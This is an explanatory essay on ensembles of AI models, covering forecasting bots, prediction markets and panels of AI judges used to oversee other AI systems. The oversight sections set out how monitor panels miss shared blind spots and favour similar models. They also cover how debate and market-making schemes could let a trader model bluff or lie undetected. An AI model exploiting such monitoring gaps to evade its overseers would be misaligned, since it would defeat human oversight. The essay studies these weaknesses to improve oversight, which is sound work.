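In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, saw the median human forecast and then made another. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Simply averaging the model's forecast with the human median did slightly better, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. GPT-4 therefore gained from one outside opinion that reflected many people's research, whereas pooling its forecasts with those of eleven mostly weaker models gave worse results than GPT-4 achieved alone.

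### Teams of bots against professionals

More recent tournaments show a modest gain from pooling a few good forecasters. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast on 297 questions and ten professional forecasters answer 99 of them. It combined each team's yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median. A score of 0 means the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

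The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2, a gain of two or three points. The scores are too noisy to show which team size is best. The bots improved much more over time. In the main comparison, the bot team scored −1.25, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, yet the Pro team and the bot team nearly tied. This suggests that pooling helped the bots at least as much as the Pros, although 99 questions are too few to be sure.

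Adding many more bots made the forecasts worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Metaculus had seen the same pattern in spring and attributed it to the added bots being less skilled.

The "best single bot" is often already an ensemble, so these comparisons may understate the gain from combining the first few models. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, combines several runs and draws on several research services. Another bot, nostreambot, takes the median of several models and includes Grok because Grok's forecasts correlate less with those of the other models.

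Evidence is mixed on whether differences in research improve forecasts. Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but searched for information differently, and any differences in their scores could be noise. After surveying bot makers, Metaculus still advised them to work more on research than on reasoning. In both cases, Metaculus compared bots individually, so the results don't show how much a team would gain if its members found different facts.

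### Models that are hard to replace

The forecasting company Mantic tested which models matter most in an ensemble and described the test in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Mantic's agent was one of five AI agents in the top ten of a Metaculus competition open to people and bots in August 2026.

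Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with known outcomes, rewarding it for giving the right answer a higher probability. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The trained model was about level with the best general-purpose models.

Mantic then looked for the best mixture of five forecasts, which turned out to be two from the newly trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This mixture beat each model alone, but the post doesn't give the margin. Mantic seems to have chosen the mixture using the same questions on which it compared the models. On those questions, the chosen mixture could hardly score worse than the best model, because five forecasts from that model were one of the options. The gain on new questions could therefore be smaller.

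Mantic removed one model at a time and recomputed the best mixture. Accuracy fell most without Grok 4 and second most without the newly trained model, while removing any other model made little or no difference. Grok 4 was accurate, and its forecasts differed more from those of Gemini 3 Pro, the best general-purpose model, than other leading models' forecasts did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that combining them barely improved accuracy.

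These gains came from models that forecast differently, but research also mattered. Without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, the same training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached 38.6, the untrained model's score with both.

### Benchmarks that cannot separate the causes

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The top system, Cassi, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning before it gives a final answer. The Institute does not compare Cassi with its component models, so Cassi's rank doesn't show how much of its performance comes from the ensemble and how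 much from the search. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the two groups having answered different questions.

Prophet Arena, another benchmark, compares how well models reason from the same evidence by giving them all the same news sources and market prices (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). It therefore can't show what a group would gain if each model had different sources. As an event's outcome drew near, the models took in new information more slowly than the markets did.

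### When every model reads the same evidence

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* gives a clearer example of how shared evidence affects an ensemble. Three models read the same search results and judged how 1,189 Kalshi questions had turned out. (The OpenAI model was GPT-5 Nano, although the paper's tables call it GPT-4o.) Voting improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. The best voting method, which weighted votes by the models' confidence, was right 83.4% of the time.

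One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, so all three models answered "No". The error came from the evidence the models shared, as with the missing liver problem in the drug example, so a fourth model reading the same sources would probably have made it too.

The paper classifies another failure as shared bias. The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. All three models had figures that implied a cut of about $825 billion, but they answered "No" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. They were all overcautious in the same way. But one more article, reporting that the bill had been signed, would probably have corrected all three, so this failure too was partly due to missing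 evidence.

The models did worse, at 76.1%, when they read one another's reasoning before giving a final answer. The paper attributes this seven-point drop to persuasive but mistaken arguments. However, it reports that only 88 answers changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, and a net loss of two correct answers is too small to explain the drop.

The models' first answers must already have been worse in this arrangement. When all three agreed at the start, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the separate vote. The paper lists different prompts for the two arrangements, which may be part of the reason. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that discussion itself does harm.

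### AI traders on Kalshi and Polymarket

Reports of AI agents' profits on real prediction markets vary widely. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a founder says an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the story, but founders whose agents lost money have less reason to publicize their results.

A more systematic test, Prediction Arena, gave six leading models real money to trade for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites this as an example of why profit, which also depends on when an agent trades and how much it bets, is a poor measure of forecasting skill.

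Nechepurenko and Shuvalov instead compare an agent's Brier score with that of Polymarket's prices, so an agent that copies the price shows no advantage. They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved forecasts, and that an advantage of 0.01 requires about four times as many. A few months of good results may therefore be weak evidence of an agent's skill.

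There is some evidence that prices have stopped becoming more accurate. Asterisk (2026) examined thousands of Kalshi and Polymarket markets on subjects that could be useful to the public, such as wars and tariffs. Their accuracy improved until early 2025 but has not improved since. It may have declined slightly, though this could be chance.

Asterisk does not link this to AI. The typical useful market also attracted less money over roughly the same period, which could affect accuracy whether or not AI agents were trading. None of these sources measures how much of the trading AI agents do, or whether their trades have made prices less informative. To find out, a researcher would need to identify the agents' accounts and compare similar markets with more and less AI trading.

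### When models read the price

Many AI forecasts already draw on market prices. Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms, and forecasters can see the market price from ten days before their forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much this price improves forecasts, partly by comparing ForecastBench's own models with and without it.

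| Forecast on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's models without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

These models did better than answering 50% almost entirely because they saw the price, and they would have done better by copying it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, no entry clearly beat the price, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

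Models that rely on the same market price will agree even if their training has little in common. Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove that the model copied it. But a user who averages several such forecasts may be counting the market price several times.

The process becomes circular when traders treat forecasts based on the price as new evidence. Suppose an uninformed purchase moves a price from 0.50 to 0.60. Five models that would each have forecast 0.50 without the price now forecast 0.58. A trader who starts at even odds and treats these forecasts as five independent pieces of evidence will multiply the odds by 0.58/0.42 five times, reach a probability of 0.83, and buy until the price matches it. If the models are then given the new price, their forecasts will rise again, although nobody has learned anything about the event.

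Well-informed traders could profit by selling at 0.83, so this feedback should do the most damage in markets with few such traders. The first trader could also avoid the mistake by asking the models for forecasts before showing them the price.

If the models trade for themselves, they may correct the original error too slowly. Each would sell only until the price fell to 0.58, even though its own evidence pointed to 0.50. Uninformative price changes would then last longer, like many of those that Rasooly and Rozzi created on Manifold.

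### What a narrow spread means

When several models give nearly the same forecast, their agreement is useful information, but it doesn't make the forecast nearly certain to be accurate. In the study of Kalshi questions, the majority was right much more often when all three models gave the same answer.

| Models' answers | Questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, with high average confidence | 563 | 98% |
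| All agree, with lower average confidence | 415 | 75% |
| Two against one | 211 | 58% |

Overall, unanimous answers were wrong about 12% of the time. If the models had been just as accurate but made independent errors, the rate would have been about 1%. The majority answer was wrong 203 times, and 114 of those answers were unanimous, so a user who checked only the disputed answers would have missed more than half of the errors.

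The spread of numerical forecasts can be even more misleading. With $\sigma^2$ and $\rho$ as in the earlier formula for averages, the forecasts vary around their own average with an expected variance of

$$(1-\rho)\sigma^2.$$

The shared part of the error, $\rho\sigma^2$, doesn't appear in the spread because it moves all the forecasts in the same direction.

In the earlier example, ten forecasts typically miss by 10 percentage points, their errors have a correlation of 0.70, and their average misses by about 8.5 points. But the forecasts typically lie only about 5.5 points from their average. A user who assumes the errors are independent will divide 5.5 by the square root of ten and expect the average to miss by about 1.7 points, a fifth of the true figure. If the models also share a constant bias, the average will miss by more, but the spread of the forecasts will not change.

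An event can be uncertain even when the models' forecasts are close together. If ten models all forecast a probability of 0.70 and that is correct, the event still has a 30% chance of not happening.

Users can estimate how far off an ensemble is likely to be from its accuracy on earlier questions where the models agreed about as closely. For the three models that judged the Kalshi questions, the 12% error rate among unanimous answers is a more realistic guide than the 1% that independence would imply, as long as the new questions and search results resemble the old ones.

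## Overseeing AI with several AI models

Most forecasts can eventually be checked against an outcome, but many judgements about AI systems never can. Developers increasingly leave such judgements to other AI models. Language models grade benchmark answers, filter training text, choose which of two responses a new model should learn from, and monitor deployed systems for bad behaviour. Gorbett and colleagues note that models are cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human reviewers.

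A single AI judge has quirks, such as favoring long answers. Developers hope a panel will be safer because the other judges can outvote the one with the quirk, and some keep a training example only when enough judges agree on it. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* compares this to sending three engineers to check a bridge, which is reassuring only if they wouldn't all miss the same crack.

### Faults that every judge misses

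Suppose three judges each miss 10% of the faults in a model's work, and an item goes to a person if any judge flags it. If the judges miss faults independently, only 0.1% of faults get past all three.

Now suppose that 6% of faults are blind spots for every judge, and that the judges miss the other faults independently. To miss 10% overall, each judge must miss about 4.3% of the faults outside the blind spots. The chance that $n$ judges all miss a fault is then

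$$0.06 + 0.94 \times 0.0426^{\,n}$$

| Judges | All miss, if independent | All miss, with 6% blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 6.0% |

Three judges miss sixty times as many faults as they would if their errors were independent. Adding the second judge provides nearly all of the improvement, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot reduce the share of faults missed below 6%.

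This calculation covers correlation among the judges' errors. A judge's errors can also correlate with those of the model it judges, which is a problem even with a single judge. Three copies of one judge share the same mistakes, but they may still catch the faults of a model trained very differently. If one member of a varied panel shares the judged model's misconceptions, it will approve them, but the other members can still reject them.

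Resemblance to the judged model can also make a panel look better in tests than it is in use. Suppose a model's drafts contain 1,000 faults, 60 of which neither the model nor the judges can detect, and the judges catch all the others. If the model first checks its drafts and fixes three-quarters of the other 940, 295 faults remain, including all 60 that the judges miss. The panel's miss rate rises from 6% to about 20%. The self-check does no harm, because the same 60 faults get through either way. But an operator who had tested the panel on an unrelated model's faults would expect it to catch 94% of this model's faults, and it would catch only 80%.

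### Judges that resemble the model they judge

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure of how similar models are that corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. It extends an older measure that counts how often two models are both right or both wrong. CAPA treats two different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so a 51–49 split and a 49–51 split count as similar.

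Observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. If every question has $K$ options, and the models give the right one average probabilities of $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1}$$

and CAPA is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

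A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose two models agree on 75% of four-option questions. If both assign the right answer an average probability of 0.60, chance agreement is 41% and CAPA is 0.57. If both average 0.80, chance agreement is 65% and CAPA is 0.28.

CAPA adjusts for the models' accuracy but not for the difficulty of the questions. However, Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main reason for their similarity.

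The researchers used CAPA, a measure of similarity between models, to test whether judges favour models like themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to hard exam questions, without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity and accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was right on only 41% of the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model on 51%.

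The average correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking was 0.84. Much of this correlation doesn't reflect bias, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. These figures may still be slightly too high, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions is an imperfect measure of the quality of the free-text answers that the judges marked.

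Without an answer key, an AI judge can only compare an answer with what it has learned, so it will tend to accept mistakes it would have made itself. It can therefore favour a similar model without recognising it, so barring models from judging their own work doesn't remove this bias.

Differences between models can also help when one model trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from the labels of a smaller one and can become more accurate than its teacher. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of their teachers, which had already trained on the tasks.

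The gain was larger when the teacher and student were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for their difference in accuracy. The student correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right but the larger model got wrong even when trained on correct answers. The researchers attribute this to knowledge the student gained from the teacher, but some of it may be luck, because two training runs of one model usually differ on borderline questions.

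Finally, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of models in the same band from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers worry that as models' mistakes become harder to find, people will rely more on AI judges, which will themselves share more of those mistakes. They acknowledge that their results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the problem, researchers would need to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

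### Panels in practice

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
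|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better AI response | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge was Qwen3-32B in the first task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second, so nobody could have picked it without the correct labels.

In the first task, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. Some of the labels counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Using judges from different companies barely helped, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation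 to 0.46.

More accurate judges can make even more similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, but would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. A panel of six frontier models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than that of the three frontier judges alone.

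Judges can also agree because they have the same instructions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models graded 84 items on which a cheaper type of judge had been confidently wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. One explanation is that the grading criterion clearly pointed to an answer the human graders had not chosen. If so, another model would probably make the same error until somebody rewrote the criterion.

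AI judges can agree strongly with each other and still have very little accuracy. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked AI judges to predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the actual results.

### Why pairwise correlation hides blind spots

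In the blind-spot example, the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.57. Three judges with the same miss rates and pairwise correlations could all miss a fault anywhere from 2.3% to 6.2% of the time, so the pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often all three fail together.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this holds for any group of three or more models. He therefore measures directly how often all the models are wrong on the same question, a rate he calls $\beta$. A vote, or a program that chooses which model to ask, can only return an answer that some model gave, so its accuracy can't exceed $1-\beta$.

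| Task | Models | Every model wrong | Best single model | Ceiling for any combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 84.6% | 100% |

On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the AI models would fail together 2.1% of the time. The true rate was 5.2%. Chen explains the gap by suggesting that, as in the blind-spot example, there are some questions every AI model gets wrong. As more AI models are added, the statistical model's prediction falls towards zero, but the true rate does not, because they all still fail on those questions.

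The 100% ceiling on the science questions is misleading, because if 52 models guessed at random, at least one would almost always be right. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions without the multiple-choice options, there were ten that no model answered correctly.

These figures depend on a handful of questions, so grading mistakes could change them substantially. The best score on competition problems, 83.6%, is surprisingly low for a group that includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers. Five AI judges graded the free-text science answers, and they could have consistently misjudged some kinds of answers.

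Chen also tested voting within all 455 groups of three that can be formed from 15 models. On the harder questions, a group's vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member, because weaker models outvoted the stronger one. When the models were similarly accurate, combining answers from three different models was about 2.7 points more accurate than combining three answers from the best model.

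### Discussion and voting

Judges could also discuss an item before deciding. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a simple vote on the copies' first answers. The table gives average accuracy across seven benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine debate arrangements | 73.8% | 69.9% |
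| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer, and hearing an answer from another agent increases its weight. If every agent gives the right answer 60% of the time, then on average 60% of what an agent hears is right, so its average confidence in the right answer stays at 60% however long the debate lasts. A vote does better because it selects the most common answer. The model leaves out the content of the arguments, so it doesn't cover cases where a correct argument is more persuasive than a wrong one.

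Debate sometimes corrects a group's wrong answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debates overturned wrong first-round majorities 64% of the time in mixed teams and 43% in teams of identical agents. But debate did no better overall than a vote on nine separate answers, and it processed 3.4 times as much text. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in every group tested.

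Agreement after a debate may also be superficial. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni (2026) used questions that require an intermediate fact and looked for that fact in the internal activity of agents that had given in to a unanimous majority. The fact behind the original answer was usually still detectable in Qwen3.5-4B, but much less often in two other models. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. An operator should therefore record each judge's first answer and keep it visible to that judge.

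Oversight researchers often have stronger models debate in front of a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested this on code and logic problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

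Discussion seems most useful when one judge can show the others something they can check. The judges in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) looked for errors in written reasoning. Accepting every reported error let in false alarms, while a majority vote lost real errors that only one judge had noticed. A moderated discussion could remove the false alarms and recover the real errors. Discussion can't reveal errors that all the judges miss, because no judge can point them out.

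### Markets as overseers

Some researchers propose rewarding models for useful arguments, as a market rewards traders for useful information. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposes training two models together. One model, the market maker, predicts what a person will eventually believe about a question, and the other, the trader, writes an argument to change that prediction. The market maker predicts again, and they repeat this until the prediction stops moving. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. The market maker's reward depends on how well it predicted that probability, and the trader's on how far it moved the prediction.

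Suppose the question is whether a program is safe to run, and the market maker first predicts 0.80. The trader points to a line that deletes files, and the prediction falls to 0.20. The trader then shows that the program never reaches that line, and the prediction rises to 0.75. If no other argument would move it, 0.75 is an estimate of what the person would believe after hearing everything relevant. The developer then keeps the market maker and discards the trader.

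The prediction may never settle if, for every answer, some argument would change the person's mind. Both models must also optimize only for the current step. Otherwise, the trader could earn more by releasing information in small pieces, much as traders in an LMSR market can profit by bluffing.

A deeper problem is that the person's belief settles the bet, even if it is false. Hubinger acknowledges that a person may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and hopes that the trader will expose its own earlier lies because doing so would move the prediction again. That might catch deliberate lies, but it wouldn't catch a shared error. Suppose an AI judge replaces the person, and both models and the judge think that shrinking tumours proves that a drug extends life. The trader sees no error to point out, so the prediction settles on the wrong answer with high confidence.

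*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes market making for groups of language models as a way to reach the truth through an equilibrium of incentives. Whether the equilibrium matches the truth depends on what settles the bets. A bet on whether code passes a test can settle in seconds, but a bet on whether a model's advice was harmful may never settle unless somebody investigates. Rewarding traders for agreeing with each other would avoid the investigation, but it would also reward them for repeating a shared error.

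An operator could investigate a random sample of items. If people investigate one item in twenty and pay twenty times the usual amount on it, a trader that is indifferent to risk and can't predict the sample has the same incentives as if people investigated every item. The investigators still need a source of information that the models lack, such as a test, a measurement or expert knowledge.

### What panels can still do

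Panels remain useful despite their blind spots because the judges' random mistakes still cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a 2024 study by Pat Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large judge on six datasets.

Acting on every objection means that people must review more sound items. If three independent judges each wrongly object to 5% of sound items, together they will send about 14% of sound items to a person.

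People can also use disagreement between judges to decide where to look for errors. Gorbett and colleagues calculate the share of the better judge's errors that a second judge exposes by disagreeing. If each judge misses 10% of faults, that share is 90% when their misses are independent and 38% when they have the shared blind spots.

In the main test of nine judges, the majority was right on 91% of the 319 unanimous items and 63% of the 681 disputed ones. If people had reviewed every disputed item, they would have seen about 251 of the majority's 280 errors, but they would have had to review more than two-thirds of all items.

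The other 29 errors were unanimous, so no rule based on disagreement could have found them. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses such cases by estimating when a panel's approval is risky and sending those approvals to be checked against source documents. A simpler safeguard is for people to check some unanimous items at random. In a random sample of 100 unanimous items from this test, they would have found about nine errors, enough to show that the panel's unanimous verdicts were far from certain.

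## Methods that correct for shared information

An average or a vote counts shared evidence once for every agent that holds it. If an operator can identify which evidence the agents share, the operator can count it once and give full weight to the rest.

### Asking what everyone knows

Suppose four agents have all read a favourable article about the drug, which by itself puts the probability of approval at 0.70. Each has also found a separate document that is equally unfavourable. The two cancel, so each agent estimates 0.50. Averaging these estimates gives 0.50, and so does multiplying their odds. But the agents hold one favourable item and four unfavourable ones between them, so the right probability is 0.07. To reach it, the operator divides each agent's odds by the article's odds of 7 to 3, multiplies the four results together, then multiplies the product by the article's odds once.

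Chen, Fine and Huberman tested this kind of correction on groups of nine to eleven students in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* (2002; journal version 2004). In each round, one of ten states was true, and an urn held three balls for that state and one for each of the others. Every student saw some draws privately, and most also saw draws that others could see. Each student then reported two sets of probabilities, one for their own beliefs and one for what they thought everyone knew. The second set earned more if it closely matched another student's, which gave students a reason to report the evidence they shared.

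If student $i$ gives state $s$ a probability of $p_{is}$ and reports $q_{is}$ as common knowledge, the corrected forecast is proportional to

$$\prod_i \left(\frac{p_{is}}{q_{is}}\right)^{\beta_i}$$

where $\beta_i$ adjusts for the student's attitude to risk, which the researchers estimated from an earlier market. The table shows how far each forecast was from one based on every draw, as a percentage of the distance for a forecast that ignores all the evidence. Lower is better.

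| Public draws | Market | Best student | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected using the real public draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, seen by all | 64% | 70% | 157% | 62% | 21% |
| Two, seen by all (repeat) | 69% | 65% | 205% | 56% | 18% |
| One, seen by all | 81% | 62% | 152% | 43% | 22% |
| One, seen by half | 53% | 67% | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Two, with each student seeing one | 52% | 77% | 58% | 66% | 31% |

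In three of the five sessions, double-counting made the uncorrected forecast worse than one that ignored all the evidence. The corrected forecast beat the best student in all five sessions and the market in four. But it did much worse than the uncorrected rule had done in five earlier sessions without public draws, where the uncorrected rule scored between 14% and 28%.

The last column suggests that better knowledge of the overlap would close most of that gap, but the two corrections also treat the public evidence differently. The formula above divides it out completely, while the version in the last column counts it once.

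The market did about as well with public draws as without them. This may depend on the type of market. Bullen and McKenzie's *Pari-mutuel information aggregation mechanisms with public knowledge* found that public information did bias betting markets in which the winners split the pool.

The method assumes that people can separate what they alone know from what everyone knows. An operator running copies of one AI model may not need to ask them to do this, because the operator can give another copy only the shared documents and use its forecast as the common part. This would correct for shared evidence, but not for shared errors in interpretation. If every copy misreads its own document in the same way, the correction will treat the misreadings as independent evidence and multiply them together.

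### Moving away from the expected answer

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) use a simpler correction called pivoting. Each person gives an estimate and guesses the average of everyone else's estimates. In the simplest version, the minimal pivot, the corrected figure is twice the average estimate minus the average guess. If agents forecast 0.60 on average and expect the others to average 0.55, the corrected forecast is 0.65.

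For example, suppose the shared evidence points to 0.50, the agents' private evidence points to 0.70 on average, and each agent gives the two equal weight. Their forecasts average 0.60. An agent doesn't know what private evidence the others have, but its best guess is that their evidence points to its own forecast. It therefore predicts that the others' forecasts will be halfway between 0.50 and its own. These predictions average 0.55. The average forecast is higher than the average prediction, which shows that the private evidence points higher than the shared evidence.

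With many agents, the noise in the private evidence averages out and the best estimate is close to 0.70. If $\bar f$ is the average forecast, $\bar g$ the average guess about others, and $w$ the weight that agents give their private evidence, the best estimate for a large crowd is

$$\bar f + \frac{\bar f - \bar g}{w}.$$

The operator usually doesn't know $w$. The minimal pivot sets $w$ to 1, which gives the smallest correction. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) doubles that correction, which gives 0.70 in this example. He proves that in Palley and Soll's model, this is the largest fixed correction that never gives a large crowd a higher expected squared error than the plain average does.

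Pivoting deals with some shared mistakes but not others.

| | Average forecast | Average guess about others | Minimal pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Shared evidence points 0.10 too low | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.625 |
| Every agent reads its private evidence 0.10 too low | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.575 |

A mistake in the shared evidence and a common misreading of private evidence each lower the average forecast by 0.05. After pivoting, the first lowers the result by 0.025 and the second by 0.075. So pivoting can reduce the influence of a misleading article that every agent has read, but it amplifies an error that all the agents make in reading their own documents.

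Palley and Soll tested the method by asking people to estimate how often biased coins land heads. Rilling reports that when everyone saw some shared flips and some of their own, the minimal pivot reduced the typical error from 7.5 percentage points to 5.3. When the better-informed people all saw the same extra flips, the error fell only from 9.3 to 8.5, which could be chance. AI agents that all find the same web page are closer to the second case.

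The participants' estimates, and their guesses about others, also leaned towards 50%. Palley and Soll suggest that some people assumed the coins were fair. Pivoting helped least with coins that nearly always landed the same way, where that assumption was most wrong.

Copies of a model that have seen only the question should expect the others to answer as they do, so pivoting does not change their average. This is reasonable because they have no private evidence to recover. Pivoting fails when agents have private evidence but still expect everyone to agree with them. Their own forecasts will then match their guesses of the others' forecasts, so the correction will be zero even though it is needed.

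### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, apply a related idea to votes. Their rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, most people they asked thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said Philadelphia expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who knew it was wrong expected to be outvoted. The correct answer therefore got more votes than predicted, so the rule chooses it.

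Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would say "yes" if it were not, while 90% would if it were. People know these percentages but not which case is real, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say "yes". If only 60% do, "yes" is less popular than predicted, so the method chooses "no" even though most people said "yes".

Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where most predictions about other people's votes were close to an even split and so gave the rule little information.

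The surprisingly popular rule can also correct for shared evidence. When art professionals judged whether a work was worth more than $30,000, they all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counted that knowledge once per person. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule classified a work as worth more than $30,000 when about a quarter of the professionals voted that way.

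A prediction market needs an outcome to settle bets, but the rule doesn't, so it could in principle help panels of AI judges. It could correct an error that most of the judges share, provided a few know the right answer and know that they are in the minority.

Near-identical models could easily break this second condition. If every agent expects all the others to answer as it does, the average prediction always equals the actual vote share. For example, if nine agents vote "yes" and one votes "no", the nine predict 100% "yes" and the one predicts 0%. The average prediction is 90%, which matches the actual share, so no answer is surprisingly popular.

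Suppose instead that the dissenter correctly predicts 90%. The average prediction becomes 99%, and "no" wins. This is useful if the nine share a misconception, but "no" would also win if the nine were right and the dissenter was wrong. A single dissenter that predicts it will be outnumbered therefore overrules agents that are too sure of agreement.

### Tests with language models

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the surprisingly popular rule with a majority vote for language models. In a simulation with two options, four models were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time and made independent errors. The majority vote was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the surprisingly popular rule.

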